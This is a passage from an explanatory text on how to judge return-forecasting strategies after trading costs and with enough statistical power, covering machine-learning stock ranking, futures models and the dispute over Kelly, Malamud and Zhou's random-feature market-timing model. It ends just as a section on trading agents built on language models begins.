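| Money in the strategy | Gain after spread and price impact | Profit a year |
|---|---|---|
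| $100,000 | 1.6% | $1,600 |
| $3.6 million | 0.6% | $21,600 |
| $8.1 million | 0% | $0 |

Dollar profit is highest at a size of $3.6 million and falls if more money is added. A backtest that ignores price impact would show the same 2 points at every size. Splitting the orders over several days would raise the capacity, but the forecast may lose its value while the trader waits.

Borrowing costs and taxes can affect returns as much as the trades do. An investor with 150% exposure who borrows at one percentage point above the cash rate pays an extra 0.5 points a year. Frequent selling may also make tax due sooner. If an investment gains 8% a year for ten years and gains are taxed at 20%, an investor who sells and pays tax every year earns 6.4% a year after tax, while one who sells only at the end earns about 6.8%. That difference of about 0.4 points a year would be enough to cancel the rule's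 timing gain.

### How many years it takes to detect a gain

Investors can estimate most costs fairly accurately in advance, but the gain from a forecast takes much longer to measure. The table shows how many years of returns give a one-sided test at the 5% level an 80% chance of detecting the gain. It assumes a rule like the one in the ten-year example, whose timing gain has a volatility of about 6.9% a year.

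| True timing gain a year | Years needed |
|---|---|
| 0.4 points | about 1,850 |
| 1 point | about 300 |
| 2 points | 74 |
| 4 points | 19 |

Campbell and Thompson's forecast would also take a long time to confirm. If its true monthly R² is 0.43% and their model holds, researchers would need about 120 years of data to have an 80% chance of detecting its predictive power. Their 79-year test period gives a chance of about 65%.

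The time needed also depends on the test. Testing the alpha of a strategy based on this forecast takes the same 120 years, but testing whether its Sharpe ratio exceeds the market's takes more than 400. Most of the forecast's benefit comes from what it adds to a market holding, which the Sharpe ratio test does not measure directly.

O'Connor (2024), in *Revisiting Hypothesis Testing with the Sharpe Ratio*, criticises Ledoit and Wolf for not discussing their method's low statistical power, and says that many researchers have applied it to samples that are far too short. In his example, a portfolio has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.52, its benchmark has a ratio of 0.35, and their returns have a correlation of 0.8. The chance of detecting the difference is 32% with thirty years of data and 78% with a century. By O'Connor's formula, a correlation of 0.95 would raise the thirty-year chance to about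 84%.

He adds that a test with little power can lead to overfitting. An analyst whose good strategy fails the test will probably try others until one passes, and that one may have passed by luck.

A gain of one or two percentage points a year would matter a great deal to most investors. For a gain of that size, the estimate and its confidence interval are more informative than whether the result is statistically significant. If the interval runs from −4 to 5 points a year, the data can't show whether there is a gain, and the decision should depend more on known costs and the economic reasons for expecting one.

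### Forecasts that only some traders can use

One objection to judging forecasts by one investor's profit is that another investor may be able to use them. The learned rule loses money when each trade costs 5 basis points, but a trader who pays 1 basis point would keep 0.2 of the 0.4 points. A pension fund that has to buy shares this month anyway could use the forecast to choose the day, without making extra trades.

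A forecast that is unprofitable for most traders can still be profitable for one with low costs, which is one reason why weak patterns can last. *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* argues that competition reduces the profit from a pattern until the marginal trader, who only just finds it worth trading, gains nothing after costs. A pattern can therefore persist because only the fastest or best-capitalised traders can profit from it, or because it is too small or too costly to exploit on a large scale. But this does not show that a given forecast has value. Anyone who claims that it does still has to identify the low-cost trader and calculate the forecast's value using that trader's costs and size.

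A weak forecast may also be useful when combined with others. The learned rule's α/V is only about 0.06, but an equally weighted combination of a hundred independent forecasts of the same quality would have a ratio of about 0.6. Some of the trades would also cancel out, reducing trading costs.

A hundred such forecasts are hard to find. Most signals overlap, and an investor can't tell from ten years of data which of them have any value. If the investor instead fits the weights to those ten years, the formula for fitted weights given earlier implies an out-of-sample ratio of only about 0.1. The way to test an input is to run the whole strategy with and without it, on data not used to choose it, and compare the results after costs.

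## Machine-learning forecasts of stock returns after costs and constraints

Forecasting individual stocks instead of one index gives an investor many weak forecasts to combine. Every month, a program can rank thousands of companies by their forecast returns, then buy the highest-ranked stocks and short the lowest. Machine learning has produced its best-known results in finance this way. Later researchers have studied how much of the profit an investor could actually have collected.

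### Thirteen methods and 30,000 stocks

*Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (Gu, Kelly and Xiu, 2020) compared thirteen forecasting methods on nearly 30,000 US stocks from 1957 to 2016. The methods ranged from ordinary regression to decision trees and neural networks with one to five hidden layers (intermediate calculations between the inputs and the forecast). Each stock had more than 900 inputs: 94 company characteristics, such as size, valuation and recent returns; eight economic variables; the interactions between these variables and the characteristics; and the company's industry.

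They first fitted the models on data from 1957 to 1974, chose the settings on validation data from 1975 to 1986, and kept 1987 to 2016 for testing. During the test period they refitted the models once a year, adding a year to the fitting period and moving the validation years forward.

An ordinary regression on all the inputs had a monthly out-of-sample R² of −3.46% because it fitted noise. A regression on just three characteristics reached 0.16%, and the best neural network, with three hidden layers, reached 0.40%.

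Each month, Gu, Kelly and Xiu bought the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and shorted the tenth with the lowest, giving larger companies more weight. Using forecasts from a four-layer neural network, this portfolio earned 27.1% a year before costs, with a volatility of 20.1% and a Sharpe ratio of 1.35. The best of thirteen worthless methods would be expected to reach a Sharpe ratio of only about 0.3 over thirty years, so luck in choosing the method can't explain the result. When every stock had equal weight, the ratio was 2.45, which suggests that small companies contributed a great deal to the performance.

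### Why the stock-level benchmark is zero

The R² of 0.40% compares the network with a forecast of zero for every stock, whereas researchers usually compare market forecasts with the historical average. Gu, Kelly and Xiu chose zero because a single stock's own average return is extremely noisy. If a stock's monthly returns have a variance of σ², using the average of n past months as a forecast adds σ²/n to the expected squared error. With five years of data, this is 1/60 of the variance, or 1.7%, several times the best network's gain. When Gu, Kelly and Xiu used each stock's own average as the benchmark instead, the R² of every method rose by about three percentage points, which would have made some useless forecasts look excellent.

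Zero is therefore a harder benchmark than a stock's own average. A single average for all stocks is harder still, because it can be estimated much more precisely from decades of data. Suppose the typical stock beats cash by 0.8% a month and monthly stock returns have a standard deviation of 16%. Forecasting 0.8% for every stock would then score 0.8²/(0.8² + 16²), or about 0.25%, against zero. A good part of the network's 0.40% could come from forecasting that stocks will beat cash on average.

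The long-short portfolio doesn't have this problem, because a forecast that is the same for every stock gives no ranking to trade on. The portfolio's return is better evidence of skill than the R².

### Ranking stocks and timing the market

Gu, Kelly and Xiu also combined their stock forecasts into a forecast for the S&P 500. An investor who timed the index with the three-layer network would have had a Sharpe ratio of 0.77, compared with 0.51 for buy-and-hold.

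This is much weaker evidence than the long-short result, and some of the gain was probably luck. If the two returns had a correlation of 0.7, the difference would have a standard error of about 0.14 over thirty years. The difference would then be 1.8 standard errors, before any allowance for picking the best network. By Campbell and Thompson's formula, a gain of that size also requires a monthly R² of about 2.6% relative to the long-run average, more than the 1–2% that the best models are said to reach for the market.

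Some simple arithmetic shows why the same program can look so much better at ranking stocks. Suppose it makes N bets a month, sized in proportion to its forecasts, and each forecast has a small correlation k with the outcome. If the outcomes are independent and equally volatile, expected profit grows in proportion to N·k and its standard deviation in proportion to √N, so

annual Sharpe ratio ≈ k × √(12N)

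An R² of 0.4% means k = √0.004, or about 0.063.

| Independent bets a month | Annual Sharpe ratio | Years for an 80% chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 129 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 13 |
| 40 | 1.39 | 3 |
| 100 | 2.19 | 1.3 |

A ratio of 1.35 corresponds to about 40 independent bets a month, far fewer than the thousands of positions held, because stocks in the same industry move together, as do stocks that look cheap on the same measures. Even so, 40 independent bets are much better than one. Holding some stocks and shorting others also cancels most of the market's movement, the main source of noise in a timing strategy.

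A program that ranks stocks also has more data to learn from than one that times the market. *Residual Learning in Empirical Asset Pricing* (Peng and Wang, 2026) uses 3.57 million monthly stock returns from 1963 to 2023, a period with only 732 monthly returns on the market. Adding stocks doesn't help much with timing, because an interest rate is the same for every company in a given month. A test of whether low rates tend to precede good months for the market would still have 732 data points.

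In *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024) retested 29 predictors of the whole market's return from 26 papers published after 2008, along with 17 older ones, on data to the end of 2021. More than a third of the newer predictors were no longer significant even in-sample, and half of the rest did poorly out-of-sample. So at most about ten of the 29 passed both tests.

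The in-sample failures are especially telling because the data included the periods in which the original researchers had found each variable, which should have favored these variables. An earlier version, *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, also checked whether coefficients stayed similar in both halves of the sample. It concluded that a handful of variables still worked reasonably well but that predictive performance overall "remains disappointing".

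### Very small and distressed companies

The ranking results raise a more practical problem because a simulation can short a tiny, financially troubled company at the quoted price, while an investor may find few shares to borrow and may move the price by trading.

In *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions*, Avramov, Cheng and Metzker (2023) found that profits from machine-learning strategies fell considerably when they excluded microcaps (the smallest companies by market value), distressed companies or periods of high market volatility. The *Internet Appendix to Machine Learning versus Economic Restrictions* gives detailed results for a three-layer network from 1987 to 2017. The portfolios invest equal amounts in each stock, and the returns are before costs. The last column removes what the portfolio earned from six known factors: the market, size, valuation, profitability, investment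 and momentum.

| Stocks included | Long-short return a month | Return a month not explained by six factors |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.47% | 2.24% |
| No microcaps | 1.24% | 0.35% |
| Only companies with a credit rating | 1.37% | 0.65% |
| Rated companies, excluding the months around a downgrade | 0.67% | −0.03% |

Dropping microcaps halved the return and removed most of the alpha, so simpler strategies that buy cheap or profitable companies could earn much of what remained. Most of the decline came from the stocks that the network bought, whose average return fell from 2.35% to 1.52% a month. The return of the stocks it shorted rose from −0.12% to 0.27%.

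No investor could have traded the portfolio in the last row, which looks like the most damaging result. Avramov and colleagues removed each company from twelve months before a credit downgrade until twelve months after it, and nobody knows a year ahead which companies will be downgraded. This excluded many of the stocks that were about to collapse, which a good model should short, so the return on the shorted stocks rose from 0.06% to 1.10% a month. The row shows that the network made much of its money by identifying companies heading for trouble. That ability may still have been valuable, although shorting such companies is often expensive.

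The microcap test also slightly understates the network's performance, because the network was trained partly on the stocks that were later excluded. When Avramov and colleagues trained it only on larger companies, the return rose from 1.24% to 1.51% a month and the unexplained part from 0.35% to 0.66%. An ordinary regression trained on all stocks earned 0.47% among the larger companies. The network therefore still outperformed simpler forecasts, though both earned less than they did with microcaps included.

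### Charging for turnover

According to Avramov and colleagues, reasonable trading costs reduce the profits further because the portfolios change so much from month to month. Suppose an investor replaces half of the stocks on each side every month, and each side is as large as the investor's wealth. The investor then trades twice that wealth each month. If trading costs 0.25% of the amount traded, the monthly return without microcaps falls from 1.24% to about 0.7%. With microcaps, the return is 2.47% before costs, but less than 0.5% after them if trading such small stocks costs 1%. Fees for borrowing shares would reduce these returns further.

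An investor who can't short at all could still use the ranking. Without microcaps, the top tenth of stocks earned 1.52% a month, while the average across all ten groups was 0.99%. If half the holdings were replaced each month at the same 0.25% cost, the advantage over holding the whole list would fall from 0.53 percentage points a month to about 0.28, or a little over three points a year. That would be valuable, though far less than the 27% a year of the original long-short portfolio. Avramov and colleagues also report that the signals remained profitable in long positions and in recent years.

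### Predictors that nobody had in 1987

All these tests start in 1987, but their lists of company characteristics came from research published over the following decades. Many of those characteristics became known because they had predicted returns during the test period, so the tests are only pseudo-out-of-sample.

To measure the effect of choosing signals with hindsight, Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) gave their models more than 18,000 signals built from company accounts, instead of the ones that later became famous. The strategies still earned positive and statistically significant returns out-of-sample, but significantly less than earlier studies had reported. Signals built from past returns gave similar results.

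Hindsight explains some of the difference, but perhaps not all of it. An investor in 1987 already had reasons to care about earnings and book value, and would not have treated 18,000 ratios as equally promising. A program that has to find the useful ratios without that guidance faces a harder task. An investor could probably have earned something between the two results.

### Deeper networks on the same history

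Recent studies have reported still higher simulated profits. In Gu, Kelly and Xiu's study, networks with more than three or four layers did no better than shallower ones. Peng and Wang overcame this limit with residual learning, in which each new layer adds a correction to the previous layer's result instead of replacing it, so a layer can leave the result unchanged when no correction is useful.

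They tested networks of different depths on US stocks from 1987 to 2023, again giving large companies more weight. Deep residual networks had a long-short Sharpe ratio of 2.07, compared with 1.92 for shallow ones and 0.89 for deep networks without residual learning. They report that the gap between deep networks with and without residual learning persists after trading costs and the exclusion of very small companies. But a better model can keep its lead after costs even if both models lose much of their profit, so an investor can't infer from this how much of the 2.07 would remain.

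The comparison between 2.07 and 1.92 is less secure. If the two portfolios' returns had a correlation of 0.9, the difference would be about two standard errors over 37 years. Gu, Kelly and Xiu had already tested their networks on thirty of those years. Peng and Wang drew on that study and several later ones when designing their own, and their 153 company characteristics come from a list published in 2023, so their test is not fully out-of-sample either.

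Short tests are more recent but provide very little evidence. In *Trained, Frozen, or Absent*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retested their own model, which ranks 2,000 Tokyo stocks and contains a small simulated quantum circuit. Their earlier paper had reported a Sharpe ratio of 0.538 over 22 trading days, 72% above that of the best conventional model. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio estimated from 22 days is about 3.4, more than six times the reported ratio. Over 241 days, the result was no longer significant.

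They also found a serious error in a common way of preparing these data. When a company splits each share in two, the price halves without anyone losing money, so researchers adjust earlier prices to match. Publicly circulated programs for this data set made the adjustment in the wrong direction. This produced 1,091 false daily moves of more than 50%, compared with 565 without adjustment and three with the correct adjustment.

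In a new test over 500 trading days, no version of the model had a return distinguishable from zero, and every version lost money when tested on 2,000 US stocks. Two years is too short to rule out a useful strategy, since the standard error is about 0.7, but the new test leaves no reason to believe the original claim.

### Futures from 2010 to 2024

Futures avoid some of the difficulties with small stocks because they are easy to short and many are cheap to trade. Saly-Kaufmann, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *How do standard time series forecasting benchmarks translate to finance?*, compared 16 types of model on futures for bonds, commodities, energy, currencies and stock indices. They first trained the models on data from 1990 to 2010, then moved forward through a test period from 2010 to 2024. Each model output daily positions directly and was trained to maximise the Sharpe ratio instead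 of forecast accuracy.

Several of the models were transformers, the type of network behind large language models. The most successful models were variants of the LSTM, an older design that updates a running memory with each new day's data. The comparison portfolio always held the contracts and used no forecasts.

Every portfolio in the table has a volatility of 10%. The last column subtracts one basis point per trade, which Saly-Kaufmann and colleagues give as a typical cost for these futures. This calculation assumes that turnover means the value traded in a year as a multiple of wealth.

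| Portfolio | Sharpe ratio before costs | Return a year before costs | Turnover a year | Return after 1 basis point a trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive holding | about 0.5 | 4.8% | – | about 4.8% |
| Simple linear model | 0.77 | 7.7% | 354 | 4.2% |
| iTransformer | 0.38 | 3.8% | 36 | 3.4% |
| PatchTST (a transformer) | 0.75 | 7.5% | 614 | 1.4% |
| Standard LSTM | 1.48 | 14.8% | 948 | 5.3% |
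| xLSTM (an LSTM with a larger memory) | 1.79 | 17.9% | 483 | 13.1% |
| VLSTM (an LSTM that also selects its inputs) | 2.40 | 24.0% | 967 | 14.3% |

A cost of one basis point would push the simple linear model below the passive portfolio and remove almost all of the standard LSTM's advantage. VLSTM would break even at about 2.5 basis points and xLSTM at about 3.7. Their returns would fall to that of the passive portfolio at 2.0 and 2.7 basis points, respectively. VLSTM trades twice as much as xLSTM, so its lead over xLSTM would disappear at about 1.3 basis points.

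These figures conflict with another result in the study. Saly-Kaufmann and colleagues report that VLSTM kept the highest final wealth at every cost they tried, up to 5 basis points, but with a turnover of 967, a cost of 5 basis points would take about 48% of wealth a year. Many contracts could bear costs of 5 to 10 basis points, while the heavily traded short-term bond futures could bear very little.

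The comparison with the passive portfolio is also puzzling. They report an information ratio, which is the average difference in returns divided by the standard deviation of that difference. It was 0.85 for VLSTM, 0.80 for xLSTM and −0.06 for the standard LSTM. The LSTM's ratio is strange because its portfolio earned 14.8%, against 4.8% for the passive one. At equal volatility, and with the correlation they report, the ratio should be about 0.8. They may have compared the returns before adjusting both portfolios to the same volatility, when the models were taking less risk. If so, VLSTM's lead over passive holding is larger than 0.85 suggests, at least before costs.

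A Sharpe ratio of 2.40 over fifteen years is too high to be the luckiest of 16 worthless models, which would be expected to score less than 0.5, but two other explanations are harder to dismiss. The simulation uses each day's closing prices to choose positions that it takes at the end of the same day, and VLSTM trades almost nine-tenths of its total positions daily, so its profit may depend on prices that an investor could not have got. Delaying every trade by a day, as Sullivan and colleagues did with technical rules, would be an easy way to test this. Two of the researchers had also built a trend-following model around the same VLSTM design in 2024, so they may already have known that it suited part of the test period.

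## A disputed case: timing the market with thousands of random features

A walk-forward test can show that a strategy made money on returns that came after the data used to fit it, but not why. In a dispute over one market-timing model, both sides accept the simulated profit but disagree about whether the model learned anything from its data.

In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2022; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2024), Kelly, Malamud and Zhou forecast the monthly return on the US stock market with up to 12,000 inputs and as few as 12 observations. They argue that larger models time the market better, which contradicts the usual advice to keep a model small when data are scarce.

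### From 15 predictors to 12,000 features

The study starts from 15 standard predictors, such as the dividend yield, inflation, the Treasury bill rate and the market's return in the previous month. A program then turns them into random features and trades on them:

1. It draws a random number for each of the 15 predictors, multiplies each predictor by its number and adds up the results.
2. It doubles the sum and takes its sine and cosine, which gives two features.
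3. It repeats this with new random numbers until it has the desired number of features, up to 12,000.
4. It fits a regression of the market's monthly return on these features over the past 12 months.
5. It uses the regression's forecast for the next month as the investor's exposure, then moves forward a month and fits again.

The features contain no information beyond the 15 predictors, but they let a linear regression approximate curved relationships, such as stocks doing well only when interest rates are moderate.

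Kelly and colleagues tested models of many sizes on data from 1930 to 2020 and averaged the results over 1,000 random draws. Average returns rose with the number of features. The largest model had a Sharpe ratio of 0.47 before trading costs, and its alpha had a t-statistic of 2.9. Its information ratio, here meaning alpha divided by the volatility of returns the market does not explain, was 0.31.

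The study's introduction describes 0.47 as an improvement over buy-and-hold, but its results table gives 0.47 as the strategy's own Sharpe ratio. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, put the market's ratio at 0.51 over almost the same years, so the strategy alone did slightly worse than the market. The earlier formula for alpha gives the best combination of strategy and market a ratio of √(0.51² + 0.31²), or about 0.60.

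### Why very large regressions need not fail

The program fits its models by ridge regression, which chooses the coefficients that minimise

average squared error + z × sum of squared coefficients

A larger penalty z pulls the coefficients towards zero. The ratio of 0.47 comes from a model with z = 1,000, but models with almost no penalty did nearly as well.

Without a penalty, a regression becomes unstable when it has about as many features as observations. It can then fit every past return exactly, but only with huge coefficients, which produce extreme forecasts. When Kelly and colleagues fitted an unpenalised linear regression to 12 months of data using their 15 original predictors, its out-of-sample R² was −9,764%.

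With many more features than observations, many different sets of coefficients fit the past exactly, or "interpolate" it. As z shrinks toward zero, ridge regression approaches the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Suppose the training data is a single month in which the return is 2% and every feature equals 1. With two features, the smallest coefficients that fit are 1% each, and their squares add up to 2. With 100 features, each coefficient is 0.02%, and the squares add up to 0.04. If each feature is then randomly 1 or −1 in the next month, the forecast has a standard deviation of 1.4% with two features and 0.2% with 100.

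According to *Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026), models that interpolate their data with almost no regularization come close to the best possible accuracy in several prediction problems. Researchers call this benign overfitting. In *The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly (2025) advises using as many features as one can compute.

However, a large model's errors can fall as it grows even when there is nothing to learn. Guo and colleagues give a formula for the case in which returns are unpredictable and the features are independent and equally variable. When an unpenalised model has c times as many features as observations, with c above 1, its extra squared error is the noise variance divided by c − 1. The extra error is ten times the noise variance at c = 1.1, equal to it at c = 2, and 0.1% of it at c = 1,000, the size of the largest model here. The forecasts improve because they shrink towards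 a constant, so a falling error curve is no evidence that a model has found a pattern.

Kelly and colleagues' theory also predicts that profits rise with model size, because a larger model can approximate the true relationship more closely. But the profits in their worked example are small. Nagel (2025) points out in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* that, with ten features per observation, the strategy achieves only about a seventh of the Sharpe ratio available to someone who knows the true relationship. That is a Sharpe ratio of about 0.05 per period, or about 0.17 a year if the periods are months, far below the 0.47 in the backtest.

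### Momentum without learning

Nagel argues that the strategy made money for a much simpler reason:

1. With more features than observations, the unpenalised model's forecast is a weighted sum of the 12 returns in its training window. The weights depend on how closely the current features resemble those of each past month.
2. Most of the predictors change slowly, so recent months usually resemble the present most and get the largest weights. The model therefore tends to hold more of the market after it has risen, which is a momentum strategy.
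3. When the predictors are volatile, even recent months look different from the present. All the weights shrink, and so does the investor's position.
4. The result is a momentum strategy that takes larger positions in calm periods. The model would follow it whether or not momentum had ever been profitable.

With thousands of random features, the similarity between two months is approximately exp(−2 × d²), where d is the distance between their predictor values. Suppose d² grows by 0.15 for each month between them in a calm period and by 0.30 in a volatile one.

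| Months ago | Similarity in a calm period | Similarity in a volatile period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| 12 | 0.03 | below 0.001 |

The model's weights differ somewhat from these similarities because the regression also adjusts for how much the past months resemble one another. Kelly and colleagues also rescaled the features within each window. Even so, Nagel calculated forecasts directly from similarities, with a small adjustment for the rescaling, and they had a correlation of 0.93 with those of the 12,000-feature model.

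A forecast that is a weighted sum of past returns can still reflect real learning. Given decades of data, the method could find months long ago when the predictors looked as they do now, and average the returns that followed. With a 12-month window, it can only reweight the past year's returns.

To check his explanation, Nagel built a rule that needs no regression. It gives the latest return a weight of 12/78, the one before it 11/78, and so on down to 1/78, then divides the total by the average variance of the predictors. This rule had an information ratio of 0.39, compared with 0.26 for the random-feature model. The model's ratio is lower than 0.31 partly because Nagel, unlike Kelly and colleagues, did not divide returns by their recent volatility. After he controlled for the simple rule as well as the market, the model's ratio fell to 0.10, with a t-statistic of 0.9. The rule explains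 about two-thirds of the model's alpha, though this doesn't prove that the two strategies are identical.

Kelly and colleagues had considered momentum after the journal's editor, named in their acknowledgements as Nagel, raised it. They found that the model had a significant alpha over a standard 12-month momentum strategy, but that strategy did not adjust for the volatility of the predictors. They also found that removing any one of the three fastest-moving predictors hurt the forecasts most, and took this as a sign that the model used short-term information. But those predictors also contribute most to the differences between months, so removing them would change the weights in Nagel's account too.

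The two sides also disagree about why the strategy cut its exposure before 14 of the 15 recessions in the sample. Kelly and colleagues say the model learned to do this. Nagel argues that predictors become more volatile as a recession approaches, which automatically reduces the position. His simple rule also tended to cut its exposure before recessions, although it learns nothing from past returns.

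### Two tests with altered data

If the model learns from its training data, it should behave differently when the patterns in those data change. Nagel tested this in two ways.

In one test, he added a random shock to each month's return and subtracted 20% of it from each of the next two months' returns. The shocks were large enough that the altered returns tended to reverse instead of continuing in the same direction. In the other, he kept the actual returns and altered the predictors. For each predictor, he calculated the monthly changes that its previous value did not explain, flipped their signs at random, and rebuilt the series from the results. This removed most of the predictors' information about future returns but preserved how slowly each one moved and when it was volatile.

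The table shows the information ratios, with t-statistics in brackets.

| Data | Random-feature model | Simple momentum rule |
|---|---|---|
| Actual returns and predictors | 0.26 (2.4) | 0.39 (3.7) |
| Returns that tend to reverse | −0.19 (−1.8) | −0.43 (−4.1) |
| Predictors with randomly flipped changes | 0.23 (2.2) | 0.39 (3.7) |

The model kept following momentum when returns reversed, and it did almost as well with scrambled predictors as with real ones.

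The loss in the reversal test is only borderline significant, and no method could have detected such weak reversals within one window, because a correlation estimated from 12 observations has a standard error of about 0.3. But a method with no built-in preference would then have earned roughly nothing, whereas this one lost money. In the actual data, 12 months are also too few to show that momentum is profitable.

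Nagel's test with scrambled predictors responds to a similar one by Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*. According to Nagel, they replaced the predictors with artificial series that moved just as slowly but had constant volatility, and the strategy stopped working. Together, the two tests suggest that the useful information is in the timing of the predictors' volatility. Nagel accepts that a flexible model could in principle learn a link between volatility and future returns, and his test does not rule this out. But his account of the weights explains the same result without any learning.

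### The missing intercept

Guo and colleagues focus instead on the intercept, a constant that most regressions include in every forecast. If no predictor is useful, the best forecast is the intercept alone, which then equals the average return.

Kelly and colleagues left the intercept out of their model. Their theory sets the market's expected excess return to zero, although they acknowledge this is not true of US stocks. Kelly and Malamud defend the choice by saying the average monthly return is close to zero, at 0.7%. But 0.7% a month is more than 8% a year, which is the entire reward for holding the market.

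Without an intercept, the regression can fit that average return only through the features. Over 12 months, slow-moving predictors barely change, so many of the features are almost constant. If a feature stays near 0.5 and the average return is 1% a month, a coefficient of 2% produces a forecast of about 1% every month. Such features can therefore substitute for an intercept. Centring the features, by subtracting each one's average over the window, prevents this.

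Guo and colleagues compared several versions of the model with a rule that sets exposure in proportion to the market's average return over the past 12 months. They call this the historical average, but it is itself a simple momentum strategy and differs from the long-run average used in earlier comparisons. The models in the table have 12,000 features and z = 1,000, and the period is 1931 to 2020.

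| Strategy | Sharpe ratio | Correlation with the 12-month-average rule | t-statistic of alpha against the market | The same, after also controlling for the 12-month-average rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The market | 0.51 | – | – | – |
| 12-month-average rule | 0.43 | – | 2.7 | – |
| Original model | 0.46 | 0.50 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Model with an intercept and centred features | 0.45 | 0.97 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
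| Model with centred features but no intercept | 0.12 | 0.00 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

The 12,000 features add almost nothing to a 12-month average when the model includes a proper intercept. The model loses most of its performance if it has neither an intercept nor a way to approximate one.

Guo and colleagues also selected the penalty using only the data in each training window, since an investor in 1931 could not have known that z = 1,000 would work well. In 48% of months, this method selected the largest penalty available, which effectively discards the features. They then replaced the features in each window with those from a randomly chosen period, while keeping the actual returns. In 100 such runs, the Sharpe ratio was mostly between 0.42 and 0.44. It was 0.43 with the correct features, so the model did no better with the correct economic data than with data from randomly chosen periods.

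This evidence is stronger for the modified model than for the original. The original model's returns had a correlation of only 0.50 with those of the 12-month-average rule, and its alpha was still close to significant after controlling for that rule. Nagel's rule, which also adjusts for volatility, describes the original strategy better.

The intercept represents what an investor can earn without forecasting, so a model that only reproduces an average return has to be compared with buy-and-hold.

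From 1975 to 2020, the market had a higher Sharpe ratio than the model, at 0.56 compared with 0.39 for the original version and 0.35 for the version with an intercept. The model did better from 1931 to 1974, when both versions had a ratio of about 0.55 and the market had 0.46. Kelly and colleagues also report that the information ratio was about half as large in the later period, and Nagel finds that almost all of the gains came before the 1970s.

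### The defence of complexity

Kelly and Malamud say in their reply, revised in November 2025, that the criticisms have little bearing on the theory or the results. Kelly works for AQR, an investment firm, and Malamud consults for it. For example, they distinguish the number of features, which they call nominal complexity, from a model's effective complexity.

Guo and colleagues measure the fitted model's effective complexity, which is roughly the number of free parameters it behaves as though it had. With 12 observations, this number cannot exceed 12, however many features there are. When the program chose its own penalty, the median was about 2.5. The difference between effective complexity and the number of coefficients helps Kelly and Malamud explain why a model with 12,000 coefficients does not produce wild forecasts. But it also makes any gains harder to credit to complexity, since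 the fitted model is effectively small.

Other critics questioned how Kelly and colleagues measured performance. Berk pointed out that the published Sharpe ratios are averages over 1,000 random draws, so they don't describe a strategy that anyone could have followed. Buncic averaged the forecasts across draws before calculating performance, and found that larger models then did no better than small ones. Kelly and Malamud reply that an average of many small random models is effectively a large one, which is a good answer because 1,000 draws of 12 features contain 12,000 features in total. The choice of averaging method makes little difference to the largest models, which are the ones Nagel studied. Most of the improvement from adding features comes early. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025) uses 600 features with 12 months of data because adding more brings no further benefit.

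Cartea, Jin and Shi show that errors in measuring the predictors can reduce the benefit of a larger model. Fallahgoul derives bounds which imply that nobody can learn a complex relationship from training windows as short as these.

According to Guo and colleagues, Kelly and Malamud also object that Nagel designed his momentum rule after seeing the model's results, so investors did not already have it as an alternative. This would matter if Nagel were offering the rule as a fair competitor, although investors did not have random features of this kind before 2007 either. The objection does not affect whether the rule correctly describes what the model does.

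Kelly reports that performance also improves with model size in international stocks, bonds, commodities and currencies. This makes it less likely that the original result was a fluke of US data. But it doesn't show whether the models learned from the data or followed momentum because of how they were built, since momentum could have been profitable in those markets too.

Chen and colleagues make a broader case in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, the source of the lower bound on true predictability described earlier. Like Nagel's argument, the bound relies on the fact that the forecast is a weighted sum of past returns. L is the sum of the squared weights, averaged over the test period, and measures how much past noise gets into the forecasts. If returns were unpredictable, the model's R² would be about −L. Chen and colleagues treat any better score as evidence of a hidden pattern.

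They fitted models to data from 1933 to 1989 and tested them up to 2024. With 95% confidence, they estimate that the true monthly R² for the US market is at least 9% using one type of feature and 19% using another. The best models they tried reached only 1% to 2%. The 19% bound is a very strong claim, because an investor who knew such a relationship could earn an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.7.

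Some of their other results support the method. They applied it to 14 financial series, including the market's return, and one version of the bound had a correlation of 0.80 with the best R² from their nonlinear models. The bound therefore seems to help identify which series are easier to forecast, although no model has come close to the bound for the market itself.

Even if the bound is right, it doesn't show that the 12-month model found the hidden pattern. If 57 years of data is too little to learn the pattern, 12 months should be far too little. Chen and colleagues' work fits well with Nagel's and Fallahgoul's on this point.

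### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Nagel writes that there are sound reasons to expect large, well-regularised models to beat small ones, and Guo and colleagues do not claim that the market's expected return is constant. Neither side disputes that a regression with thousands of features can avoid wild forecasts, or that small samples limit what it can learn. They disagree about whether this strategy's alpha came from relationships the model found in its training data.

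A model that learns from its data should usually improve when given more. In the market-timing study, the Sharpe ratio fell from 0.47 with a 12-month training window to 0.42 with 60 months and 0.41 with 120. But in a related study of individual stocks, random-feature models did better with 360 months than with 12, which Nagel regards as a sign that they had learned something. This evidence is not decisive, because a defender of the market-timing model could argue that relationships change and make old data misleading.

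A clearer test would be to plant a known pattern in the data. A researcher could keep the actual predictors but generate artificial returns that depend on some of them in a known way, then reverse that relationship and run the model again. A model that learns the pattern should reverse its positions, while one that only follows built-in momentum would not. The pattern would need to involve fast-moving predictors, because returns that depend on slow-moving ones would have momentum of their own.

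Future market returns will not settle the dispute soon. If the true information ratio is 0.31, a test at the 5% level needs about 64 years of new data for an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting the 0.10 that remained after Nagel controlled for his momentum rule would take more than 600 years.

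## Trading by language models, compared with holding the market

The models in the last two sections learned only from market data supplied by researchers. A large language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text, so a trading agent can prompt it to choose what to buy or sell. At each decision, the agent's program puts prices, news and current holdings into a prompt, then passes the model's orders to a broker or simulator.

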